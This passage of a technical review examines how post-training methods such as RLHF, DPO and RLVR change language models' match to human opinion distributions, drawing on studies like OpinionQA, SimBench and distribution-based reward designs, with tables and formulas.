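Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards liberal and wealthy people, but text-davinci-003 matched those groups' opinions less closely than davinci did, and its match with other groups fell further. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, so it could not match any group whose members disagreed. Its answers were closer to the most common view among liberals and moderates than to the actual spread of their views. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

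This comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI published too little to establish that text-davinci-003 started from davinci, and some of the other tuned models had only supervised training. The shift was also not universal. For the ideological and income groups, the scores of AI21's tuned model stayed within 0.03 of those of the base model j1-grande.

All nine models matched the opinions of some groups poorly, including people aged 65 or over, widowed people and Mormons. OpenAI had reported that almost none of the raters for an earlier model were over 65. But the base models also matched these groups poorly, so the choice of raters cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers told the models to answer as a member of a particular group, most came somewhat closer to that group's opinions, but the gaps between groups remained.

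Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries using 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They tested an Anthropic model trained with RLHF and Constitutional AI, which guides training with a set of written principles. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. Among survey respondents, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose that answer.

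The study had no base model for comparison, and the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. The tilt towards these countries may therefore come from pretraining, which used mostly English text.

Asking the model to answer as someone from a particular country would also changed its answers without making them representative of that country. By default, it assigned a probability of 0.8% to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, a view held by about 31% of both Americans and Russians. When the researchers asked how someone from Russia would answer, this rose to 73.9%. The probability of "morally acceptable" was 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose that answer in the survey. Asking questions in Russian instead of English did not make the model's answers most similar to those of Russians.

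Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on the same collection of questions. The distance from Americans' answers, where 0 is a perfect match, rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after post-training for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. For GPT-3 it rose only from 0.40 to 0.42. The original LLaMA started at 0.38, and two models built from it, Alpaca and Tulu, reached 0.41 and 0.52. Sorensen and colleagues label both as RLHF models, but their developers trained them with SFT alone. Training a model to imitate example answers can therefore move it away from public opinion about as far as a full post-training recipe does.

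### SimBench

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, made a much broader comparison. They combined 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality tests, with participants from more than 130 countries, and tested 45 models. For each question, they compared the model's distribution over the options with the shares of people who chose them. The score is

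100 × (1 − D(model, people) / average D(even split, people))

where D is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. The average covers all the questions in a dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100, and always predicting an even split scores 0 on average. Suppose that average is 0.30. If people split 90/10 and the model predicts 75/25, D is 0.15 and the score is 50.

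The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Ten models did worse than an even split.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They grouped the questions by the entropy of the human answers, from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8 (roughly a 76/24 split on a yes-or-no question), and became a loss on the most divided questions. A 60/40 split, with an entropy of 0.97, falls in the range where tuning lowered scores. Across the groups of questions, the correlation between entropy and gain was −0.942.

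Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. In their statistical analysis, tuning lowered the entropy of the models' predictions, which subtracted 1.74 points. Its other effects, such as better instruction-following, added 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72.

The base models' advantage on divided questions may be weak evidence of knowledge of opinion. An even split is a good guess when people are nearly evenly divided, so a model that had no information about opinion and gave every answer equal probability would also do better as disagreement increased. With the same average of 0.30, an even split scores 67 on a 60/40 question and −33 on a 90/10 question. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.2 overall, barely better than an even split.

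The study also used token probabilities to measure base models but asked tuned models to write out percentages. When it used token probabilities for the tuned models as well, their scores fell sharply, often far below zero. The gains from tuning therefore depend partly on the method of measurement. The gains also reflect how well the models can describe a population, which is different from how much their own answers vary.

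The results for OLMo 2 allow a comparison between training stages. From SFT onwards, the method of asking is the same.

| OLMo 2 model | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion parameters | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion parameters | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

DPO lowered the smallest model's score by 8 points but raised the other two models' scores by 30 and 8.5 points. RLVR changed all three scores by less than two points. Hu and colleagues attribute the worse predictions on questions that divide people to the way RLHF concentrates probability, but these results do not show that preference training makes predictions worse in general. The scores combine questions people agree on with questions that divide them, so DPO could still have made predictions worse on the divisive ones.

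Five of the strongest models also did worse at predicting the answers of a particular group than those of the general population. Scores fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 5.0 for political groups, but only 1.2 for men and women. The researchers chose the questions on which groups differed most, so the drop would probably be smaller on typical questions.

### Training that preserves several views

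A one-sided default need not be a problem if users can still get other views by asking. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether they still can after a model is trained towards one view. The researchers used questions about everyday decisions with two possible actions, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one end with SFT, then repeated the experiment with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

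With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training continued with any of the three methods, they also became worse at taking the opposite side when told to, even on topics absent from the training data. With RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty made this loss greater. In most failures, the model could not identify which action matched the requested view. Much less often, it identified the action correctly but did not choose it. Additional training on identifying the matching action restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged, so a developer could keep a preferred default and still have a model that can take other views when told to. The training was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial models learn from far more mixed data.

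Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to control the default. The developer chooses how often each perspective should appear, and training maximises reward while keeping the model close to those shares. If the model must match them exactly, the optimum is

π(y) = q(s) × π\*(y | s)

where s is the perspective that answer y expresses, q(s) is its chosen share, and π\* is the ordinary RLHF optimum. With a 60/40 target, the reward still decides how the model argues for each side, but no longer how often it takes that side. In practice, a language model judges which perspective an answer expresses. In their experiments, the method increased reward on one cultural scale while moving the default on another closer to its target.

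Siththaranjan and colleagues change the reward model instead, so that it predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no label showing which. They gave each answer a score near the bottom of its predicted range. The reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 13% of jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. Such cautious scoring avoids answers that some raters strongly reject, but it may also suppress an answer that a minority strongly wants. The team did not train a language model with this reward model.

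If survey data exist, a model can learn directly what share of people gave each answer. Jo trained the small model Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on Pew questions with a proper scoring rule, using the public's answers as the target. The average distance from those answers was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on new questions afterwards. Applying one temperature to all the original model's answers reduced the distance to 0.17, so just making the model less certain achieved more than half of the improvement. Training on a different dataset, from the game show *Family Feud*, also made the model lose its ability to write creatively.

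For questions without survey data, *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to generate several perspectives within each demographic group, then averages the predicted answers. Its error was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than that of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on texts from different communities. On new questions, it also did better than fine-tuning on survey shares for three of four models, but clearly worse for Mistral-7B. Weighting all groups equally worked slightly better than weighting them by size, so the benefit may come more from averaging many views than from representing the population accurately.

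*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) also uses no human labels. Its hypothesis is that pretrained models already contain the value profiles of different populations, and its method tries to elicit a profile by making the answers for a given persona consistent with one another.

Another approach is to train a model to include several views in each reply, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with a single small model. Automating the reward for this requires a judge that can tell when two passages express different views, which current models do unreliably. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on passages built from 762 opinions about 100 controversial topics and found that the models overestimated the number of distinct viewpoints. A judge with this fault could reward a reply for stating one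 view in several ways.

### When a model should not mirror the public

A model should not aim to match public opinion when a question has a well-supported answer, such as whether the Earth is flat. Predicting public opinion on such questions can still be useful. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu and colleagues give the example of vaccination, where the medical evidence can be clear while attitudes vary with trust in institutions, religious belief and experience. An official planning a vaccination campaign would need to know those attitudes.

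On questions of value, the most common view may be harmful, and a model that matches the population will repeat it most often. Sorensen and colleagues suggest excluding unreasonable answers first, although somebody then has to decide what is unreasonable. Presenting every view risks false balance if a weakly supported position appears equal to a strong one, so they suggest stating how much support each view has. They also point out that random variation is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support.

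Santurkar and colleagues warn that models that adopt whatever view a user requests could increase polarisation and create echo chambers. They present their scores as a way to examine models, and they advise developers against optimising for them indiscriminately.

Public opinion also changes. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated a population in which each person has an AI assistant that learns their values and pulls those values back towards what it has learned. If the assistant's influence was strong and did not adapt, people's values fell behind changes in their circumstances. The simulation assumes this influence rather than measuring it in real users. A model trained to match a survey could have a similar effect, since it would keep expressing opinions from the year of the survey until its developers retrained it.

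## Predicting how people disagree

A model whose own answers favour one side may still be able to predict how people will divide. A content moderator could use such predictions to choose which posts need a human decision. In SimBench, instruction tuning made these predictions more accurate where people agreed and less accurate where they were evenly split. Ni and colleagues concluded that training on checkable answers makes them less accurate.

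### Fifty matched comparisons

The researchers used five sets of yes-or-no labels. One, from the Gab Hate Corpus, records whether people consider a social media post hate speech. Three, from GoEmotions, record whether a post expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. The fifth, from HelpSteer2, records which chatbot responses people find more helpful. At least four people labelled each item. From each set, the researchers took 1,000 items at random and 200 "divided" items, where at least two annotators disagreed with the majority and the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators.

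The study compared five pairs of models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. Each pair had an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model, which the study calls the RLHF and RLVR models respectively. The prompt contained the original annotation guidelines, told the model to consider ambiguity and cultural context, and asked what percentage of annotators would choose the label. The instruction-tuned models answered both directly and after a chain of thought. Half of the prompts also included five labelled examples. Five pairs, five label sets and two kinds of prompt make 50 matched settings.

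On the divided items, the reasoning models did better than the instruction-tuned models in 18% of settings. On the random items, they did better in 62% of settings on the distance between predicted and true shares, and in 40% on variance correlation, which measures how well a model identifies the items people disagree on. A chain of thought reduced the distance for the instruction-tuned models in 70% of settings on divided items and 72% on random ones. Making the four smaller reasoning models generate longer reasoning, by replacing the marker that ends it with "Wait", rarely produced a significant improvement.

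The table gives averages over the five model sizes for prompts without examples. Each cell lists the distance on divided items (lower is better), then the variance correlation on random items (higher is better). The last column shows results for ModernBERT, a small text classifier the researchers trained on human labels for 1,250 to 2,000 items per collection.

| Labels | Instruction-tuned, direct | Instruction-tuned, chain of thought | Reasoning model | ModernBERT |
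|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.272, 0.362 | 0.202, 0.363 | 0.240, 0.374 | 0.246, 0.426 |
| Chatbot preference | 0.233, 0.143 | 0.207, 0.177 | 0.222, 0.136 | 0.094, 0.003 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294, 0.183 | 0.237, 0.192 | 0.260, 0.236 | 0.148, 0.277 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279, 0.337 | 0.217, 0.329 | 0.261, 0.331 | 0.153, 0.487 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223, 0.096 | 0.193, 0.116 | 0.246, 0.121 | 0.138, 0.249 |

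The published averages for divided items swap the hate speech and chatbot figures, so the table uses averages calculated from the results for individual models.

On divided items, the reasoning models did worse on all five sets than instruction-tuned models that used a chain of thought, but better on four sets than instruction-tuned models that answered directly. When the prompt included examples, the reasoning models did worse than both on four sets.

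### What the divided items measure

The 18% understates how well the reasoning models did, because a reasoning model won a setting only if it did at least as well as its instruction-tuned partner did both with and without a chain of thought. If the reasoning model and its partner's two modes were equally good, each would come first about a third of the time. By that standard, 18% is still poor, but 62% on the random items is good. According to the paper's text, reasoning models had no significant advantage on random items, but its table marks the 62% as statistically significant.

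Guesses near 50% also score well on the divided items. The true shares all lie between one third and two thirds, so a program that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 0.167, which is lower than every language model's average distance in the table. A low distance on these items may therefore mean only that a model tends to predict shares near 50%.

On chatbot preferences, ModernBERT had by far the lowest distance on divided items (0.094), but its variance correlation on random items was 0.003, so it had essentially no ability to tell which responses people would disagree about. On the other four sets, its variance correlation was higher than every language model's average, which is better evidence that human labels help.

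A moderator needs to know which posts are contested, and variance correlation measures more directly how well a model identifies them. The reasoning models averaged higher on it than instruction-tuned models with a chain of thought on four of the five sets, both with and without examples. This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Ni and colleagues draw. Their reasoning models' predictions were too one-sided on contested items, but the models were not generally worse at finding those items.

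### Distilled models and DeepSeek-R1

Four of the five reasoning models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and were not themselves trained with RLVR. The labels on the 8-billion-parameter pair are nearly reversed, because the "RLHF" model, Tülu 3.1, comes from a family whose training recipe ends with RLVR, while the "RLVR" model is a distilled one. Ni and colleagues chose Tülu because Meta's instruction-tuned Llama refused to classify hate speech.

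Only DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with RLVR. The next table separates its comparison with DeepSeek-V3 from the other pairs, averaging over the five label sets. Each cell lists the instruction-tuned model with a chain of thought first and the reasoning model second.

| Pairs and prompt | Distance on divided items | Variance correlation on random items |
|---|---|---|
| Four distilled pairs, no examples | 0.211, 0.253 | 0.231, 0.244 |
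| Four distilled pairs, five examples | 0.232, 0.271 | 0.228, 0.244 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, no examples | 0.214, 0.217 | 0.255, 0.223 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, five examples | 0.263, 0.238 | 0.226, 0.242 |

The distilled models account for the deficit on divided items. They won only 4 of their 40 settings there, while DeepSeek-R1 won 5 of 10. R1 was worse than V3 at identifying contested items when the prompt had no examples, and slightly better when it had some. One pair of models is too few to establish the effect of RLVR, but this comparison doesn't show the harm that the main result suggests.

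Ni and colleagues also read the reasoning of R1 and V3 on 40 posts. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the guideline and treated every annotator as applying it in the same way, while V3's covered how people from different backgrounds might react. One post accused technology companies of meeting in secret to steal an election for "the left". R1's reasoning did not count the left as a protected group, whereas V3's was that people on the left might find the post offensive. V3 could also overestimate how many annotators would call a post hate speech. For the words "DEFEND EUROPA", it predicted 60% and R1 predicted 30%, but none of the annotators did.

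The researchers suggest that training on mathematics and code leads a model to focus on the objective parts of a prompt. This is plausible, but they chose the posts on which the two models' predictions differed most, so 85% is not an estimate of how often R1 reasons like this in general. V3 predicted the more even split on 87.5% of these posts, a tendency that makes predictions more accurate when people are divided but less accurate when they agree.

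*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, finds mixed results in research on whether reasoning helps models capture disagreement. It also notes that instruction wording, presentation order and label design can all shape disagreement, and that models rarely represent these causes. A model that assumes everyone reads a guideline the same way would also miss them.

### Stating a split and sampling one

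Ni and colleagues also estimated the shares from ten sampled answers. Asking for a percentage gave a smaller distance in 98% of settings on divided items. But when sampling, they asked the model which label most annotators would choose, so a model that gave the same label ten times was following instructions. The result is weak evidence about whether a model can answer as different people would.

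*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer test, using 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey to compare base models with their post-trained versions. In one task, the model directly stated the share of people choosing each of four options. In the other, it answered many times in free text as a survey participant, and a judge model assigned each reply to one of the options. The table gives the total variation distance from the human shares, averaged over the general public and six political, economic and religious groups. An even split across the four options would score 0.271.

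| Model family | Stating shares: base, post-trained | Answering as a participant: base, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.236, 0.213 | 0.263, 0.458 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.278, 0.285 | 0.248, 0.372 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.223, 0.185 | 0.274, 0.427 |

Post-training generally improved the stated shares but made the sampled answers much worse, even with the post-trained models' sampling temperature raised to 1.5 to encourage variety. The base models' sampled answers barely beat an even split, but they came closer to the real pattern of differences between groups. They shrank those differences to about 70% of their true size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them.

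A post-trained model can thus predict how opinion divides even when its own answers don't reflect that division. The finished models had been through several kinds of training, so the comparison cannot show whether preference training or RLVR caused the gap.

### Rewards for one person's or one group's answer

If RLVR makes a model treat contested questions as though they had one answer, this may be because its usual training tasks do have one. RLVR can also use tasks where the correct answer depends on a given value or demographic group. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on two such tasks. In Value Kaleidoscope, the model reads a situation, such as stealing food to feed orphans, and a value, such as the right to life, and decides whether the value supports the action,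 opposes it or does neither. In OpinionQA, which is built from Pew surveys, the model predicts the most common answer within a demographic group.

| Method | Value Kaleidoscope: Llama, Qwen | OpinionQA: Llama, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no training | 62.4%, 65.5% | 53.5%, 55.7% |
| SFT on answers | 77.1%, 78.8% | 67.7%, 69.4% |
| SFT on reasoning from GPT-4.1 mini | 76.9%, 76.1% | 65.8%, 66.1% |
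| RLVR | 81.1%, 81.3% | 72.3%, 70.2% |

RLVR was the most accurate method in every column. It also beat the much larger GPT-4.1, which scored 76.5% and 66.3% using a chain of thought without training on the task. With RLVR, Llama needed 10% to 30% as many examples to match the other kinds of fine-tuning.

Llama's reasoning still included other views after RLVR. A second model, given only this reasoning without the value or group in question, recovered the final answer in 70% of OpinionQA cases, compared with 79% before training. The researchers read 20 pieces of Value Kaleidoscope reasoning that had misled the second model, and all of them weighed more than one position, with phrases such as "on the other hand". Llama's reasoning differs from DeepSeek-R1's on hate speech, so rewarding correct answers does not always produce one-sided reasoning.

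In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss election candidates, 6 German parties and 21 American survey respondents. Most models first went through SFT on written arguments. GRPO rewarded each model for matching its person's or party's answers, using the required format and keeping its reasoning close to a set length. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100 on new questions. Macro-F1 counts each possible answer equally, so a model cannot score well by always choosing the most common one. Each cell shows the score after SFT alone, then after SFT followed by GRPO.

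| Starting model | Swiss candidates | German parties | American respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4, 66.9 | 49.0, 52.5 | 42.8, 40.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.1, 65.1 | 42.9, 49.4 | 35.1, 38.4 |
| Magistral 24B | 67.6, 70.7 | 51.9, 53.2 | 39.2, 45.4 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

GRPO improved the score in eight of nine comparisons, but GRPO without the SFT stage usually did worse than SFT alone. The scores are still modest, and there were only 12 test questions for each Swiss candidate and each American. "Neutral" was the hardest answer to predict, which particularly lowered the scores for right-leaning Americans, who gave it most often.

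The models were generally worst at predicting people on the right and in the centre. To test whether this came from a bias in Llama, Berdoz and colleagues reversed every Swiss candidate's answers and retrained the models on them. Right-wing candidates became easier to predict, but were still harder than left-wing candidates had been before the reversal. If bias were the only cause, the two should have been about equally easy, so right-wing candidates' patterns of answers may also be harder to learn.

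### Why a group's answer is not its spread

Both studies reward a single right answer, and a model can learn to give that answer without learning how opinion is split within a population. Suppose 70% of one group and 45% of another, equally large group support a policy. A model that always gives each group's most common answer scores 100% on the OpinionQA task. But if its answers are used to simulate the two groups, everyone in the first supports the policy and everyone in the second opposes it. The simulated gap between the groups is 100 points instead of 25, and overall support is 50% instead of 57.5%.

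Accurate models of each person in a representative sample would together give the right distribution of opinions, but Berdoz and colleagues note that training that many models would currently cost too much. The models' errors also might not cancel out. On a map of the Swiss candidates' positions, the models of left-wing and centrist candidates were on average too far right and those of right-wing candidates too far left, so a population made up of such models would be less polarised than the real one.

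An approach that takes less compute uses one model and describes each respondent to it by traits such as age, party and income. People with the same description still disagree, so a reward for matching each person's answer favours the most common answer among them. The same happens when the reward is for matching one annotator's label, drawn at random.

### Rewards for the whole distribution

The share of people who choose each answer can also be checked, so a reward can be based on it. The most direct reward would use the squared error of the percentage a model states, the same error that ModernBERT was trained to minimise. Three studies from autumn 2026 instead train models so that their sampled answers vary as people's do.

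The obvious reward, a single score for how closely a group of samples matches the target, fails under GRPO because every answer in the group gets the same score, which produces no update. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, give each answer its own reward:

2 × (target share of the answer − its share among the other samples)

If the target is 60/40 and six of eight samples give the majority answer, each of those six matches five of the other seven and earns 2 × (0.60 − 0.71) = −0.23. Each of the two minority samples matches one of the other seven and earns 2 × (0.40 − 0.14) = +0.51. Training makes the minority answer more likely until the model's split is close to the target.

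Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with groups of 64 samples, on draws from urns and on survey questions from many countries. The prompts stated the target percentages, so the model mainly had to learn to sample from a known distribution. On new prompts, training removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond what a perfect sampler would make by chance. When the prompts omitted the percentages and the model had to infer them from context, such as the respondent's country, training removed 56% to 69% of that error. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 2.1 points.

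The size of the group matters, because a reward meant to preserve the minority can favour the majority when there are only two samples. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward, equal to twice the answer's target share minus the share of the other samples that match it. If the target is 60/40 and the two samples differ, the majority answer gets a reward of 1.2 and the minority answer gets 0.8, so their advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. If the samples match, their rewards are equal and there is no update. Every update therefore favours the majority.

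The sum of the two rewards provides the right incentive. It is 2.0 when the answers differ, 0.4 when both give the majority answer and −0.4 when both give the minority one. GRPO loses this information because it scores each answer only against the rest of its group. Team-GRPO, Gao and colleagues' correction, credits an answer with its effect on the whole group's reward.

They tested it by asking Qwen3.5-9B to answer survey questions with a single letter, as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. None of the 510 questions were in the training data. For each method, the table gives the split their theory predicts for a 60/40 question, followed by the measured error, the sum of squared differences from the real shares. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

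| Method | Two samples | Four samples | Eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 100/0, 0.491 | 80/20, 0.181 | 73/27, 0.179 |
| Arabi and colleagues' reward | same as GRPO | 65/35, 0.096 | 62/38, 0.073 |
| Team-GRPO | 60/40, 0.081 | 60/40, 0.074 | 60/40, 0.077 |

With this reward, larger groups would not bring GRPO to the target, because its split on a 60/40 question would approach 70/30 as the group grew. The bias in Arabi and colleagues' version shrinks as the group grows and is negligible with their 64 samples. The same kind of reward can therefore move a model towards public opinion or away from it, depending on how the algorithm turns the reward into updates.

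These models answered without long reasoning. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary RLVR by training Qwen3-4B to read a description of an American respondent, write its reasoning and choose an answer. Two versions started from the same SFT model. One earned a reward only for matching that person's answer. The other, called DVR, added to that reward the difference between how often people in one of the respondent's demographic groups gave the chosen answer and how often the model gave it for that group. For answers on an ordered scale, DVR uses cumulative shares.

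The next table gives accuracy on individual answers, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 when the model's distribution equals the human one) and the correlation between predicted and actual differences between groups. The supervised method directly fits the share of each answer, without reasoning. The last row is a reference that predicts the same distribution for everyone, using the true overall shares for the new questions.

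| Method | Familiar questions, new respondents | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.9%, 0.169, 0.218 | 51.5%, 0.120, 0.231 |
| Supervised fit | 47.2%, 0.008, 0.077 | 45.9%, 0.031, 0.062 |
| RLVR on accuracy alone | 51.6%, 0.104, 0.301 | 53.5%, 0.103, 0.310 |
| DVR | 52.4%, 0.068, 0.329 | 53.1%, 0.088, 0.328 |
| Same distribution for everyone | 46.4%, 0.007, −0.001 | 51.3%, 0.006, 0.012 |

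Compared with RLVR on accuracy alone, DVR reduced divergence by 34.5% on familiar questions and 14.6% on new ones, with almost no loss of accuracy. The model trained on accuracy alone was also closer to the human distribution than the untrained model, although the shared SFT stage may explain some of that. Evidently, RLVR on survey answers doesn't necessarily make predictions of opinion worse.

DVR's distributions were still much further from the human ones than the supervised fit's were, probably in part because of the accuracy reward. In an idealised case where a group splits 60/40 and nothing else distinguishes its members, the two rewards balance when the model gives the majority answer 70% of the time. The supervised fit had the opposite weakness: it matched overall opinion but largely missed how groups differ. Its divergence was almost as low as that of the reference that ignores who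 is answering, so a model can have a low divergence without being able to tell one group's opinions from another's.
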